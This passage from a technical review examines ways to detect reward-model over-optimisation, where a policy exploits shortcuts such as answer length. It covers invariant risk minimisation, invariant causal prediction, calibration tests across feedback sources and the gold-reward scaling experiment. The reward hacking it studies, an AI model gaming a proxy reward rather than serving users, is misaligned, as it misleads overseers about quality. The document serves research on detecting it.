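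Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on the image version of the problem, using random settings and 100 repetitions. With the original percentages, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the troublesome percentages, the two methods did about equally well, and for both, the model selected using the training pools was roughly as good as a constant prediction. IRMv1 therefore lost its advantage but did not do worse than ERM, whereas the theory would predict a worse result. The failure was more obvious when the network processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

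Solving the exact IRM problem would remove the extra solutions, but even exact IRM can choose the worse of two stable features. In another example from the same paper, each of two features can favour either label or be neutral, and both predict the label equally well when they aren't neutral. The first is neutral a third of the time everywhere, while the second is neutral less often in the training pools. IRM selects the second because it has the lower training loss, but the second feature is almost useless in a later pool where it is nearly always neutral. The damage in this example is small, with a worst-case loss of 0.50 against 0.47 for the first feature. Whether the code in an answer runs could behave like the second feature if the training pools were mostly programming questions.

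### Too few feedback sources

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give IRM unlimited labels from each source, so that any failure must come from the method or from the number of sources. In their model, nature first draws a label $y = \pm 1$ with a fixed probability. It then draws stable features $z_c$ and unstable features $z_e$ from normal distributions centred on either side of zero:

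$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The centre $\mu_c$ and spread $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The learner observes only a reversible mixture of the features, much as a reward model receives text rather than a list of the text's qualities.

If the mixture and the representation are both linear, IRM has a sharp threshold at $E = d_e$, where $E$ is the number of training environments and $d_e$ is the number of unstable dimensions. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, any non-trivial predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only stable features. If $E \le d_e$ and the centres $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower loss than the best stable predictor, so IRM selects an unstable predictor.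 This improves on the guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues, which gave a sufficient number of environments but didn't show what happens with fewer.

Unstable features can satisfy the constraint when they are combined. Suppose length and bullet points are both unstable features with a spread of 1. Length has a centre of 2 in pool A and 1 in pool B, while bullet points have a centre of 1 in A and 2 in B. Length is more informative in A and bullet points are more informative in B, so each feature fails an invariance test by itself. But their sum has a centre of 3 and the same spread in both pools, so the best classifier on the sum is identical in A and B and satisfies the constraint. That classifier would favour weak answers in a pool where they are long and full of bullet points, and including a suitable third pool in the test would reveal the problem.

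If a reward model can use four unstable dimensions (length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text), the threshold is five sources. Developers don't know the true number of unstable dimensions, and it may be much larger than the number they can list.

*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) tested almost the same arrangement on digit images. It added a second shortcut, a small corner patch whose position matched the label. Colour was the stronger shortcut in one training environment and the patch in the other. IRMv1 scored 93.5% and 86.4% on data like the training data, but 13.4% when both shortcuts were reversed. With colour as the only shortcut, it had scored 66.9% on reversed data. The paper's proposed replacement for IRMv1 scored 54.5% with both shortcuts reversed, little better than chance.

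Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more troubling result for nonlinear predictors, which can incur almost no gradient penalty and still use unstable features. The predictor they construct uses only stable features near the centres of the training environments, where almost all the training data lie, and every feature elsewhere, as ERM would. With 100 unstable dimensions of spread 1, one version of this predictor departs from the stable one on at most about four training examples in a million. Its gradient penalty depends on the square of that fraction, so it is tiny, and no realistic sample would distinguish the predictor from a truly invariant one.

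The predictor behaves differently when a new environment is far enough from the training environments. With two training environments, if the new centre is about 3.4 times as far from the training centres as a typical example is from its own environment's centre, the predictor matches ERM on about 98% of the new data. If the unstable features there also point strongly enough in the wrong direction, the predictor is wrong more than 95% of the time. This holds even with unlimited labels, so collecting more from the same sources would not help.

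This theorem proves that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the penalty, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. This limits the result for many applications, but less so here, because policy training can push answers beyond the range of the original data, as Singhal and colleagues found with length. A reward model could then pass every check on its feedback sources and still favour padding in the answers the policy now writes.

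Even a relation that is stable across many sources may not last. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous family of environments in which quality predicts the label equally well across a range of infinitely many environments, but gradually stops doing so outside that range. Annotators whose standards shift after data collection would produce this pattern.

### Sampling noise and small data sets

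With real data, the percentages in each source are only estimates. Kamath and colleagues simulate this with three pools in which the better answer wins 75% of the time and the longer answer wins 90%, 80% and 70%. They then shift each percentage by half a point or less. The better answer now wins 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time, so no predictor based on quality is exactly optimal in all three pools. The only predictor scalar IRM still allows is the constant one, which gives every pair the same score.

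Even with about 7,500 comparisons, a 75% win rate has a standard error of half a percentage point, and smaller sources have larger errors. Exact constraints are therefore unusable on feedback data.

IRMv1 tolerates some noise because it penalises violations of the constraint rather than forbidding them. When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was small, it gave similar results on the exact and the shifted percentages, but above some value of $\lambda$ it abruptly produced the constant predictor on the shifted pools. A developer should presumably raise $\lambda$ as the data grow, but nobody has a rule for how fast.

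Shrinking the training data makes IRMv1 drift back towards ordinary training, unlike over-tightening the constraint. When Bae and colleagues cut the number of training images per environment from 25,000 to 12,500, IRMv1's accuracy on reversed data fell from 66.9% to 58.5%. Its accuracy on data like the training data rose slightly, from 71.4% to 73.2% in one environment and from 70.8% to 71.7% in the other. The drift continued at 6,250 images per environment. The gradient penalty was close to zero throughout, so a developer watching only the penalty and the accuracy on familiar data would have thought the run with less data was better.

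Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, measured the effect over a wider range of sizes. In one version of the images, colour is a noisy copy of the label, and in another, a hidden common cause affects both. The researchers chose the penalty weight using only training environments, which makes the comparison fairer than in the original experiment. The table gives the percentage of errors when the link between colour and label reverses.

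| Training images | ERM, colour copies label | IRMv1, colour copies label | ERM, hidden cause | IRMv1, hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| 5,000 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| 10,000 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 47.0 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 44.9 |

With up to 5,000 images, IRMv1 failed as badly as ERM. It improved with 10,000 or more, but when there was a hidden cause, it never did much better than guessing. These are simple images with only one shortcut, so text may well need more data.

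Invariant risk minimisation requires many sources and many labels from each, which is difficult when the total number of labels is limited. The summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons, which was large for its time, but splitting it evenly among ten sources would leave 6,500 for each.

ERM doesn't always outperform IRM on small samples. In a regression problem with ten inputs and a hidden common cause, Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM's advantage was greatest with little data. With 50 examples, the squared distance from the correct weights was 0.59 for IRM and 1.48 for ERM. The advantage vanished in larger samples because ERM's bias happened to be small in that problem. These results may not apply to reward models, which are far more complex than a linear model with ten weights.

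### Networks that drive the penalty to zero

A network can also satisfy the IRMv1 penalty by fitting its training data very closely. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that a low training loss makes the penalty small, whatever features the network uses.

The reasoning is short. Let $R$ be the loss in one environment, let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier, and suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most $M$. Moving the multiplier downhill by $g/M$ then lowers the loss by at least $g^2/(2M)$. The loss can't fall below zero, so

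$$g^2 \le 2MR.$$

If a network memorises every label, $R$ approaches zero, and so the penalty does too. When labels are noisy, as human preferences are, a predictor can't get near zero loss without memorising the noise, which a large enough network can do. Its penalty on the training comparisons then doesn't show whether it relies on length or any other shortcut. Memorisation alone would not make the penalty small on comparisons held out of training, which is a reason to test a finished model separately.

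When training environments are similar, a model can more easily reach a low training loss by using unstable features. Yoshida and Slavakis simulated data with five stable and five unstable features, using a single number to set how much each environment varies. IRMv1's average squared error in the stable features' weights was 0.49 with two environments at 0.2 and 2, 0.80 at 0.2 and 1, and 1.42 at 0.2 and 0.6. Ignoring the stable features would have given an error of 1.

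The evidence from an actual large network is less dramatic. The experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image network with far more capacity than the digit problem needs. In the last 50 passes through the data, IRMv1's penalty approached zero while its test accuracy stayed below that of two modified versions with higher penalties. IRMv1 still scored 64.7% on coloured digits, against 30.9% for ERM, so it hadn't become equivalent to ordinary training.

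IRMv1 performed about the same as ERM on two datasets of ordinary images, which differ in style or origin rather than in an inserted shortcut. It scored 75.5% against ERM's 76.7% on one and 58.4% against 57.7% on the other.

### When IRM has an advantage

Ahuja and colleagues defend IRM by identifying the problems in which ERM fails however much data it has. If an unstable feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM keeps using that feature even with unlimited data. IRM can come close to the right predictor, and they bound the number of examples it needs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount of gradient penalty that the method tolerates. For a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors, a failure probability $\delta$ and a bound $L'$ on the gradient for any one example, it is enough to have

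$$n > \frac{16\,L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples in total. The learned weights are then within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the correct ones. Because the distance is the square root of $\varepsilon$, halving it multiplies the required number of examples by 16. The bound covers the worst case, so real problems may need far fewer.

This result is consistent with that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because it also requires many environments. For a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of environments has to grow like $n^p$. A quadratic relation in ten inputs would require on the order of 100 sources. The guarantee also covers only polynomial models.

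IRM gains nothing under covariate shift, a common situation in which the sources contain different inputs but any given input has the same expected label in all of them. The best predictor on all the features is then already invariant, and ordinary training (ERM) needs about as much data as IRM to find it. On a version of the digits with this property, the error rates with 1,000 images were 47.3% for ERM and 42.8% for IRMv1. With 60,000 images, they were 8.2% and 9.6%. Between those sizes, the method with the lower error rate changed several times.

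This matters when the same annotators judge answers from different policy checkpoints under the same instructions. If their choices depend only on the text they see, the difference between checkpoints is covariate shift, and training on the pooled comparisons should do as well as IRM. The checkpoints' answers are still worth labelling, but mainly because the reward model has not seen answers like them.

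Ahuja and colleagues produced their covariate shift with a filter that kept mostly images whose colour matched the label. The filter left the expected labels unchanged only because a digit's shape determines its label with certainty, whereas preferences are less certain. Suppose the better answer wins 75% of the time, regardless of length, and a filter keeps mostly comparisons that the longer answer won. If the filter is stricter in one pool than in the other, it can produce exactly the numbers of the original two-pool example. A better but shorter answer then wins more often in one pool than in the other, which gives IRM a difference to detect.

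In an imagined dialogue at the end of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues suggest a simple way to check whether IRM may help, which is to train a separate ordinary model on each source and compare the models' predictions on inputs that both sources contain. If the models disagree a lot, they are probably relying on shortcuts.

### Tests on text

The closest evidence for reward models comes from text classifiers, where IRM's results depend heavily on how the environments are chosen. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested IRM on naturally occurring shifts, including some in text, and found no consistent advantage over standard training. Dranker and colleagues (2021) tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It helped little when the environments were natural genres of writing, and more when the researchers built environments that differed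 in a known bias.

Grunenwald and colleagues' own main experiments are of the second kind, and in them IRMv1 always beat ERM once the shortcut reversed. On the book reviews with a shortcut created by selecting examples, accuracy after the reversal was 54.4% for ERM and 72.1% for IRMv1. On data like the training data, IRMv1 was 5.5 points less accurate than ERM.

They also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two environments. With no difference, IRMv1 behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the shortcut, and performance tended to improve as the difference grew. This is encouraging for feedback sources that differ only modestly, although a small difference is much easier to detect with 80,000 training examples.

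A harder test used short biographies, in which gender really is associated with profession. Each of ten pairs of professions had two training environments, in which gender matched the typical one for the profession 99% and 80% of the time, and a quarter of the examples were mislabelled. When the association was reversed in testing, average accuracy rose from 43.4% under ERM to 78.8% under IRMv1. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRMv1 improved accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

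The gains were smaller when the shortcut carried some meaning. The researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 87.0% when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it did not. With a strong penalty, IRMv1 narrowed the gap, to 72.6% and 67.1%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty raised overall test accuracy slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, but left most of the dependence on names. Length in a reward model is probably more like an actor's name than a meaningless inserted word, since longer answers often contain more information.

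Bae and colleagues report a smaller text test in which punctuation was a shortcut for predicting the sentiment of short review sentences. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, IRMv1 removed almost all of the harm from the shortcut. It scored 62.0% on reversed data, compared with 30.7% for ERM and 62.3% for ERM that never saw the punctuation. With clean labels, IRMv1 removed only about half of the harm. It scored 67.4%, compared with 56.2% for ERM and the 76.7% that was possible without the shortcut.

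These results don't settle how IRM would behave in a full-sized reward model. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 outputs. With tens of thousands of examples, such a classifier can't memorise its training labels, so their main experiments largely avoid the problem that Yoshida and Slavakis describe. Developers commonly train the whole network, which Grunenwald and colleagues name as the next thing to test.

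Developers who already know which feature is causing the problem may not need IRM. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 training methods, including IRM, for text classifiers whose training data come from several sources with different shares of positive labels. A classifier can learn to recognise the source from its style and then predict the label from the source, which fails when those shares change. The benchmark's datasets include clinical notes and online comments. Removing the correlation between source and label from the training data was a strong baseline.

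In randomly ordered pairs of answers, the label isn't correlated with the source. A correlation arises when users approve or reject one answer at a time and one product's users are more generous than another's. A developer can then remove it without an invariance penalty by sampling the data so that every source has the same approval rate.

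## Testing a finished reward model across feedback sources

A developer who only wants to flag a problem can test whether a finished reward model's score relates to human choices in the same way in every feedback source. This avoids much of the difficulty of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which has to find stable features while a network is still learning. The test needs no penalty weight, and memorisation can't hide a problem if the developer uses comparisons held out of training. The test also avoids the empty results of invariant causal prediction (ICP), because a single score gives only one hypothesis to test.

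### Rescaling the score in each source

The cheapest test applies IRMv1's penalty to the finished model. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, and multiply every gap by a number $w$. The Bradley–Terry loss in source $e$ and its gradient at $w=1$ are

$$R^e(w) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[-\log\sigma(w\Delta)\big], \qquad \frac{dR^e}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1} = -\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\Delta\big].$$

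The second derivative, $\mathbb{E}_e[\sigma(w\Delta)(1-\sigma(w\Delta))\Delta^2]$, is never negative, so the loss curve has one lowest point, at the best multiplier for that source. The gradient is zero when that multiplier is 1.

In the two pools, the longer answer wins 90% and 80% of the time. A reward model that scores only length, fitted to both pools together, scores the longer answer $\log(85/15)$, or 1.73, higher than the shorter one. Its gradient is $-0.087$ in the first pool and $+0.087$ in the second, and the best multipliers are 1.27 and 0.80 respectively. A model that scores only quality scores the better answer 1.10 higher and has a gradient of zero in both pools.

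With real data the developer has only a sample gradient $\hat g$, the average of $n$ terms $g_i$, one for each comparison. Squaring it, as IRMv1 does, gives on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_i)}{n}.$$

The second term is noise. For the quality-only model the variance is 0.226, so with 30 comparisons the squared gradient averages 0.0075 even though the true gradient is zero. The length-only model would have the same squared gradient with unlimited data. Small sources would therefore look unstable just because they have few comparisons.

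Splitting the sample removes this bias. The developer divides a source's comparisons at random into two halves, computes the gradient in each and multiplies the two results. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the product equals $g^2$ on average. Arjovsky and colleagues do this during training, with two separate random batches from each environment. For a finished model, subtracting the estimated variance divided by $n$ from $\hat g^2$ removes the same bias with less noise. A developer who wants only a test can skip the squaring and check whether each gradient lies more than about two standard errors from zero.

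*WildReward* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a real reward model. It fits the formula $\sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$ to half of a benchmark's comparisons, then measures how far the predicted confidence is from the actual accuracy on the other half. Larger gaps went with higher accuracy, so the gap is useful for estimating confidence. However, the experiment had only one feedback source, and a flag would need a separate $a$ for each source.

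A source can fail this check even if the reward model uses no proxy. If the annotators in one pool choose at random a fifth of the time, the better answer wins 70% of comparisons instead of 75%, and the best multiplier for the quality-only model drops to 0.77. That is close to the 0.80 of the length-only model above, so the multiplier alone can't distinguish random choices by annotators from a reward model that relies on length.

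Real annotators differ in scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied PRISM, a public data set of ratings and preferences from people in 75 countries. For each of 1,394 annotators, Raj fitted a line that converts the reward model's score into that person's 0–100 rating, and pulled each line towards the average to limit noise. These personal lines predicted held-out ratings with 8.6% less error than a single line for everybody. On pairs of answers, the correction lowered the Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero and the gain came from a minority of annotators. A developer could account for these differences by giving each source its own multiplier, but the gradient check would then have nothing left to test.

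The check also has the same weakness as scalar IRM, which accepts extra solutions that use length because their opposite errors cancel. Suppose the two answers' scores differ by 1 in half of all comparisons and by 2 in the other half. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the higher-scored answer wins 73.1% and 88.1% of the time, respectively. If the real rates are 79.3% and 85.0%, the gradient is still zero, because the two errors cancel when each is weighted by its score gap.

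### Preference rates at the same score gap

A stricter test compares the whole curve relating score gap to human preference. The developer groups each source's held-out comparisons by score gap and records how often people in each group preferred the higher-scored answer. If they preferred it 73% of the time at a gap of about 1 in one source and 65% in another, the relation between score and preference is not stable across sources.

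*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) connects this test to invariance. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. In the paper's example, a model gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, but 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind the prediction are therefore related to illness differently in the two hospitals, which suggests that the model relies on an unstable correlation.

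A classifier calibrated in every source is provably invariant across those sources. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, a single correction curve can calibrate it in every source. Developers should compare the sources with one another rather than with the reward model's own probabilities, because a model that is equally overconfident in every source is still invariant.

Because a choice between two answers has only two outcomes, equal preference rates at every gap amount to the hypothesis that ICP tests, with the score gap in place of a set of features:

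$$H_0:\quad Y \perp E \mid D, \qquad D = r(\text{first answer}) - r(\text{second answer}).$$

This test catches the predictor that scalar IRM selected when the better answer won 90% of the time in both pools and the longer one won 80% of the time in the first pool and 75% in the second. That predictor gives the same output for every pair in which the better answer is shorter, but the better answer wins 69% of those pairs in the first pool and 75% in the second. The gradient check misses this difference because it averages over pairs. Wald and colleagues show that the only predictors calibrated in both pools in this problem are the constant one and the one that uses quality alone.

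Their experiment with coloured digits is the most direct evidence that a check on finished models can work. They trained 100 models with each of three methods, then measured each model's calibration error and IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training environments. Calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on data where the link between colour and label was reversed, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Neither measurement used labels from the reversed data, and a check for over-optimisation would also have to work without such labels. But the images had one artificial shortcut, and the researchers built the environments to differ in it, so −0.92 is probably close to the best case.

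The theoretical guarantee requires more sources than most developers have. For linear classifiers and normally distributed features, Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in more than $2d$ sources must ignore all $d$ spurious features, except in degenerate cases. With four spurious features, the guarantee requires at least nine sources. The proof also assumes unlimited data from each source, and they describe it as motivation more than justification.

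They also used calibration to repair models. On a data set of toxic online comments, fitting one correction curve to the pooled data raised accuracy averaged over demographic groups from 63.7% to 77.0%, and choosing the curve to limit the worst error in any source raised it to 79.0%. Most of the gain thus came from ordinary recalibration, and on images of tumour tissue the two curves did equally well. A correction curve could not remove a length bias from a reward model, because a curve that only rises never changes which of two answers scores higher.

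Rescaling can still affect training, since multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the strength of the KL penalty. Raj reports that in a training experiment, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1, while the version with personal scales did not. Weaker optimisation pressure might explain part of that result.

### How many comparisons the test needs

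The simplest version compares two rates. These could be how often the longer answer wins in each of two pools, or how often the higher-scored answer wins at a given gap. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of comparisons needed in each pool is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

At the 5% significance level, $z_1$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning the test detects a real difference four times in five, $z_2$ is 0.84.

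| Rates in the two pools | Comparisons needed per pool |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 63.1% and 55.7% | 690 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |
| 80% and 78%, one of 20 features tested | 12,400 |

The second row uses the highest and lowest rates at which the longer answer won in the public data sets of Singhal and colleagues. Detecting a difference that large takes fairly few comparisons. Detecting a difference of two points takes many more, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. The last row applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the 20 tests so that the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. This nearly doubles the number of comparisons. A developer who tests only the overall score avoids that increase but doesn't learn which feature is responsible.

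The curve test can need more comparisons because a difference may affect only some gaps. In the scalar IRM example, distinguishing 69% from 75% takes about 950 pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Only 26% to 30% of pairs are of this kind, so the developer needs up to 3,600 comparisons per pool. If a two-point difference appears in only a tenth of the comparisons, the developer needs about 65,000 per pool instead of 6,500. That is the size of the entire summarisation data set of Stiennon and colleagues. If all the gaps differ in the same direction, the developer can combine the evidence and needs little more than 6,500.

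PRISM gives a rough idea of how large a test public data can support. Raj trained and tested the reward model on 26,876 pairs from 1,391 people. Two equal pools would hold about 13,400 pairs each, just enough for the last row of the table. Five pools would hold about 5,400 each, too few even for the row above it. A single annotator supplies only about 19 pairs on average. Choices by the same person also tend to resemble each other, and a correlation of just 0.05 among those choices would nearly double the number of comparisons needed.

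The invariance test needs fewer new labels when one source is already large and only the newest checkpoint needs labelling, but those labels could instead be used to ask people directly which checkpoint's answers they prefer. Detecting a 55% preference for the older checkpoint's answers takes about 780 comparisons at 80% power; 400 would detect it only about half the time. With 780 new labels and a much larger old source, the smallest change in a preference rate near 80% that the invariance test can reliably detect is about four points. For smaller changes, the direct comparison is a better use of the labels. It also measures whether the answers became worse, while the invariance test gives only indirect evidence of this.

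### False alarms and missed shortcuts

These sums assume that a test run at the 5% level gives false alarms 5% of the time, which is hard to achieve with several continuous features. Patel compared five test designs on simulated data with ten features, 2,000 observations and five environments. To measure false alarms, Patel tested the set of true causes, which is invariant by construction, 150 times for each of three ways of generating the label. The last column gives the power against a set that contains all the causes plus one effect of the label.

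| Test design | False alarms, linear | False alarms, nonlinear | False alarms, saturating | Power against causes plus an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group by predicted label | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.86 |
| Flexible model, group by features | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.28 |
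| The same with a local correction | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.16 |

The first design closely resembles the score-level test, so its failures are a concern for that test too. It fits one model to the pooled data, groups observations with similar predictions and compares the prediction errors across environments within each group. But observations with the same prediction can have different features, and an imperfect model makes different errors in different regions of the feature space. The design therefore rejected the true causes about half the time under two of the three mechanisms.

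A reward model gives each answer a single score, but the same gap between two scores can predict people's preferences better on some topics than on others. Suppose that when two scores differ by 1, people prefer the higher-scored answer in 75% of comparisons about chat but only 60% of those about mathematics. A source with more mathematics will then have a lower win rate at that gap. The test is right to reject invariance, but there may be no proxy for a policy to exploit, so a developer who stopped the run could be responding to a false alarm.

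Comparing only similar prompts and answers would help, and Patel's preferred design does something similar. It fits a flexible model, sorts observations into clusters with similar features, and compares the remaining errors across environments within each cluster. It then shuffles the environment labels within clusters to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. With this design, the false-alarm rates fall to between 0.060 and 0.087. The standard error with 150 repetitions is about 0.018, so only the highest rate is clearly above 0.05.

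The drawback of this design is its low power. It always rejected sets that lacked a cause, but it rejected only 28% of the sets that contained every cause and one effect (a power of 0.28). Sets of this second kind most closely resemble a reward model that tracks quality reasonably well and also favours length. Once the true causes are in the model, the extra feature explains little, and the clustering leaves fewer observations to detect it. The local correction, which also removes any linear trend within each cluster, lowers the power further because it removes some of the real difference. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no shortcut.

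Even a small excess of false alarms adds up if developers test every checkpoint. With ten independent tests, a healthy run would have a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm if the true false-alarm rate per test were 5%, and a 60% chance if it were 8.7%. Developers would need a stricter threshold for each checkpoint, and therefore more labels.

### Shifts that are too large

Large differences between environments make invariance informative, but they also make the test least reliable. When environments cover different regions of the input space, any test that matches observations imperfectly can report a difference in how people label inputs when only the inputs differ.

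The generalised covariance measure has an extreme form of this problem. It is a standard test of conditional independence that predicts both the label and the environment from the features, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. If the environments differ strongly, the features nearly determine which environment an observation came from, and the errors in predicting the environment don't shrink fast enough for the test to be valid. Patel reduced the false-alarm rate from 1.000 to 0.133 by using less smoothing, but this is still far above 0.05.

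No statistic can fully solve this, because outside the common support one source has no labels to compare with the other's. Patel also tried to build a benchmark from real data, but the tests lost their calibration on that data.

The score-level test can conceal a lack of overlap, because two sources may contain the same range of score gaps but completely different answers. A gap of 1 might separate two short answers in the original data and two very long ones at a late checkpoint. Comparing preference rates at that gap tests whether the score still predicts choices as it did, but it can't show whether annotators have changed how they treat length or the reward model is extrapolating badly. A developer should check the overlap in length, topic and format as well as in the score, and treat the result as inconclusive where the sources don't overlap.

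Closely spaced checkpoints would keep neighbouring sources similar enough to compare. But if a ten-point change happens in ten one-point steps, detecting any one step takes about 100 times as many comparisons as detecting the whole change.

### Known error bounds for ICP

A developer who wants to know which features are stable has to return to ICP, whose errors researchers have studied in more detail. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, recast its guarantee against false causes as a separate test of each feature. For feature $i$, they take the largest p-value among all sets that leave it out:

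$$p_i^* = \max_{S:\, i \notin S}\, p_S.$$

ICP names exactly those features with $p_i^* \le \alpha$.

Taking the maximum makes ICP very cautious. In one of Li and Goeman's simulations, eight of ten features were causes, but ICP identified only one of them, even at a lenient $\alpha$ of 0.2. Their alternative gives a lower bound on the number of causes in any group of features the user picks. For one group of four, it correctly established with 80% confidence that at least three were causes. This is more informative than identifying a single cause, but the guarantee still only limits how often features are wrongly identified as causes. A flag has to find spurious features, and a feature that ICP leaves out may still be a cause.

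The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the underlying test. In a simulation with 1,000 features, four of which were causes, Patel found an average of 0.38 false causes per run with 1,000 observations, because the test sometimes rejected the true set. With 500 observations, the main error was accepting wrong sets. The test accepted about 25 of the 210 candidate sets of four features, and their intersection was empty. With 2,000 observations, it accepted four sets, and the overlap with the true causes reached 0.41 out of 1. These are averages over only eight simulated systems. Linear IRMv1 scored zero at every sample size.

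Goddard, Xiang and Soloveychik (2022), in *Lower Bounds on the Error Probability for Invariant Causal Prediction*, derive a limit that no method can beat. They treat finding the cause as decoding a message sent over a noisy channel. One of $m$ features is the cause, the size of its effect is known, and the noise has variance 1. If the features have average squared sizes $P_1$ and $P_2$ in two environments with $n/2$ observations each, the probability of choosing the wrong feature is at least

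$$\frac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{m}{4(m-2)}\cdot\frac{n(P_1+P_2)}{4}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With three features and 20 observations, the minimum error is 9.7% if both sizes are 0.1, and about 0.8% if the second is 1.1. The formula contains only the sum of the two sizes, so it describes the strength of the signal and not how much the environments differ.

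In a separate simulation, Goddard and colleagues studied how the difference between environments affected the error. With three features and identical environments, the error stayed at two thirds, the same as random guessing, regardless of sample size. When the environments differed at all, the error fell as the sample grew. The first result is less informative than it looks, because the three features were also identical to each other when the environments were identical.

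A bound from Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, does depend on how much the environments differ. They consider a linear model with normal noise and two types of environment, and a set $S$ that lacks at least one cause. Let $I$ be the smaller variance of the prediction errors divided by the larger, so that $I=1$ means no detectable difference. With $E$ environments of $n$ observations each and $k = n - |S|$, their test wrongly accepts $S$ with probability at most

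$$\frac{4E}{\alpha}\left[\Big(I^{-1/4}e^{\,1-I^{-1/4}}\Big)^{k/2} + \Big(I^{1/4}e^{\,1-I^{1/4}}\Big)^{k/2}\right].$$

Both terms shrink exponentially with the sample size unless $I$ is 1, but sometimes very slowly. For two environments at the 5% level, the bound requires about 1,000 observations per environment to guarantee 80% power when $I$ is 0.5, and more than 42,000 when $I$ is 0.9. The bound is loose, since an ordinary comparison of two variances would need about 2,800 when $I$ is 0.9. It also doesn't cover sets that contain every cause plus an effect, for which Patel measured a power of only 0.28.

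Mey and Castro also ran ICP itself 300 times in each of three settings with 100 environments. It wrongly identified a feature as a cause in fewer than 1% of runs. It missed at least one cause in 34% of runs when the environments all differed, and in 50% when 99 were alike and one differed. The second setting resembles having a single new checkpoint among many older sources. When the effects of the causes changed between environments, which violates ICP's assumptions, it missed at least one cause in 97% of runs.

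Adding sources does not always make up for having few labels in each. Mey and Castro prove that, for their test, the chance of wrongly accepting a set can stay above zero as the number of environments grows without limit. If $k$ is 20 and $I$ is 0.9, the test accepts the wrong set at least 22% of the time at the 5% level. Treating each PRISM annotator as a separate source would leave about 20 comparisons in each.

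## Over-optimisation against a simulated true reward

A shortage of human comparisons limits all of these tests. Experiments with a gold reward avoid this shortage. They also show when true quality peaks, so researchers can judge whether a warning would have come in time.

### The gold-reward experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design to measure in finer detail the decline that Stiennon and colleagues had seen with human judges. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy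 by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

One of their example questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold reward is evidently a rough stand-in for human judgement, and only averages over many questions follow a clean curve.

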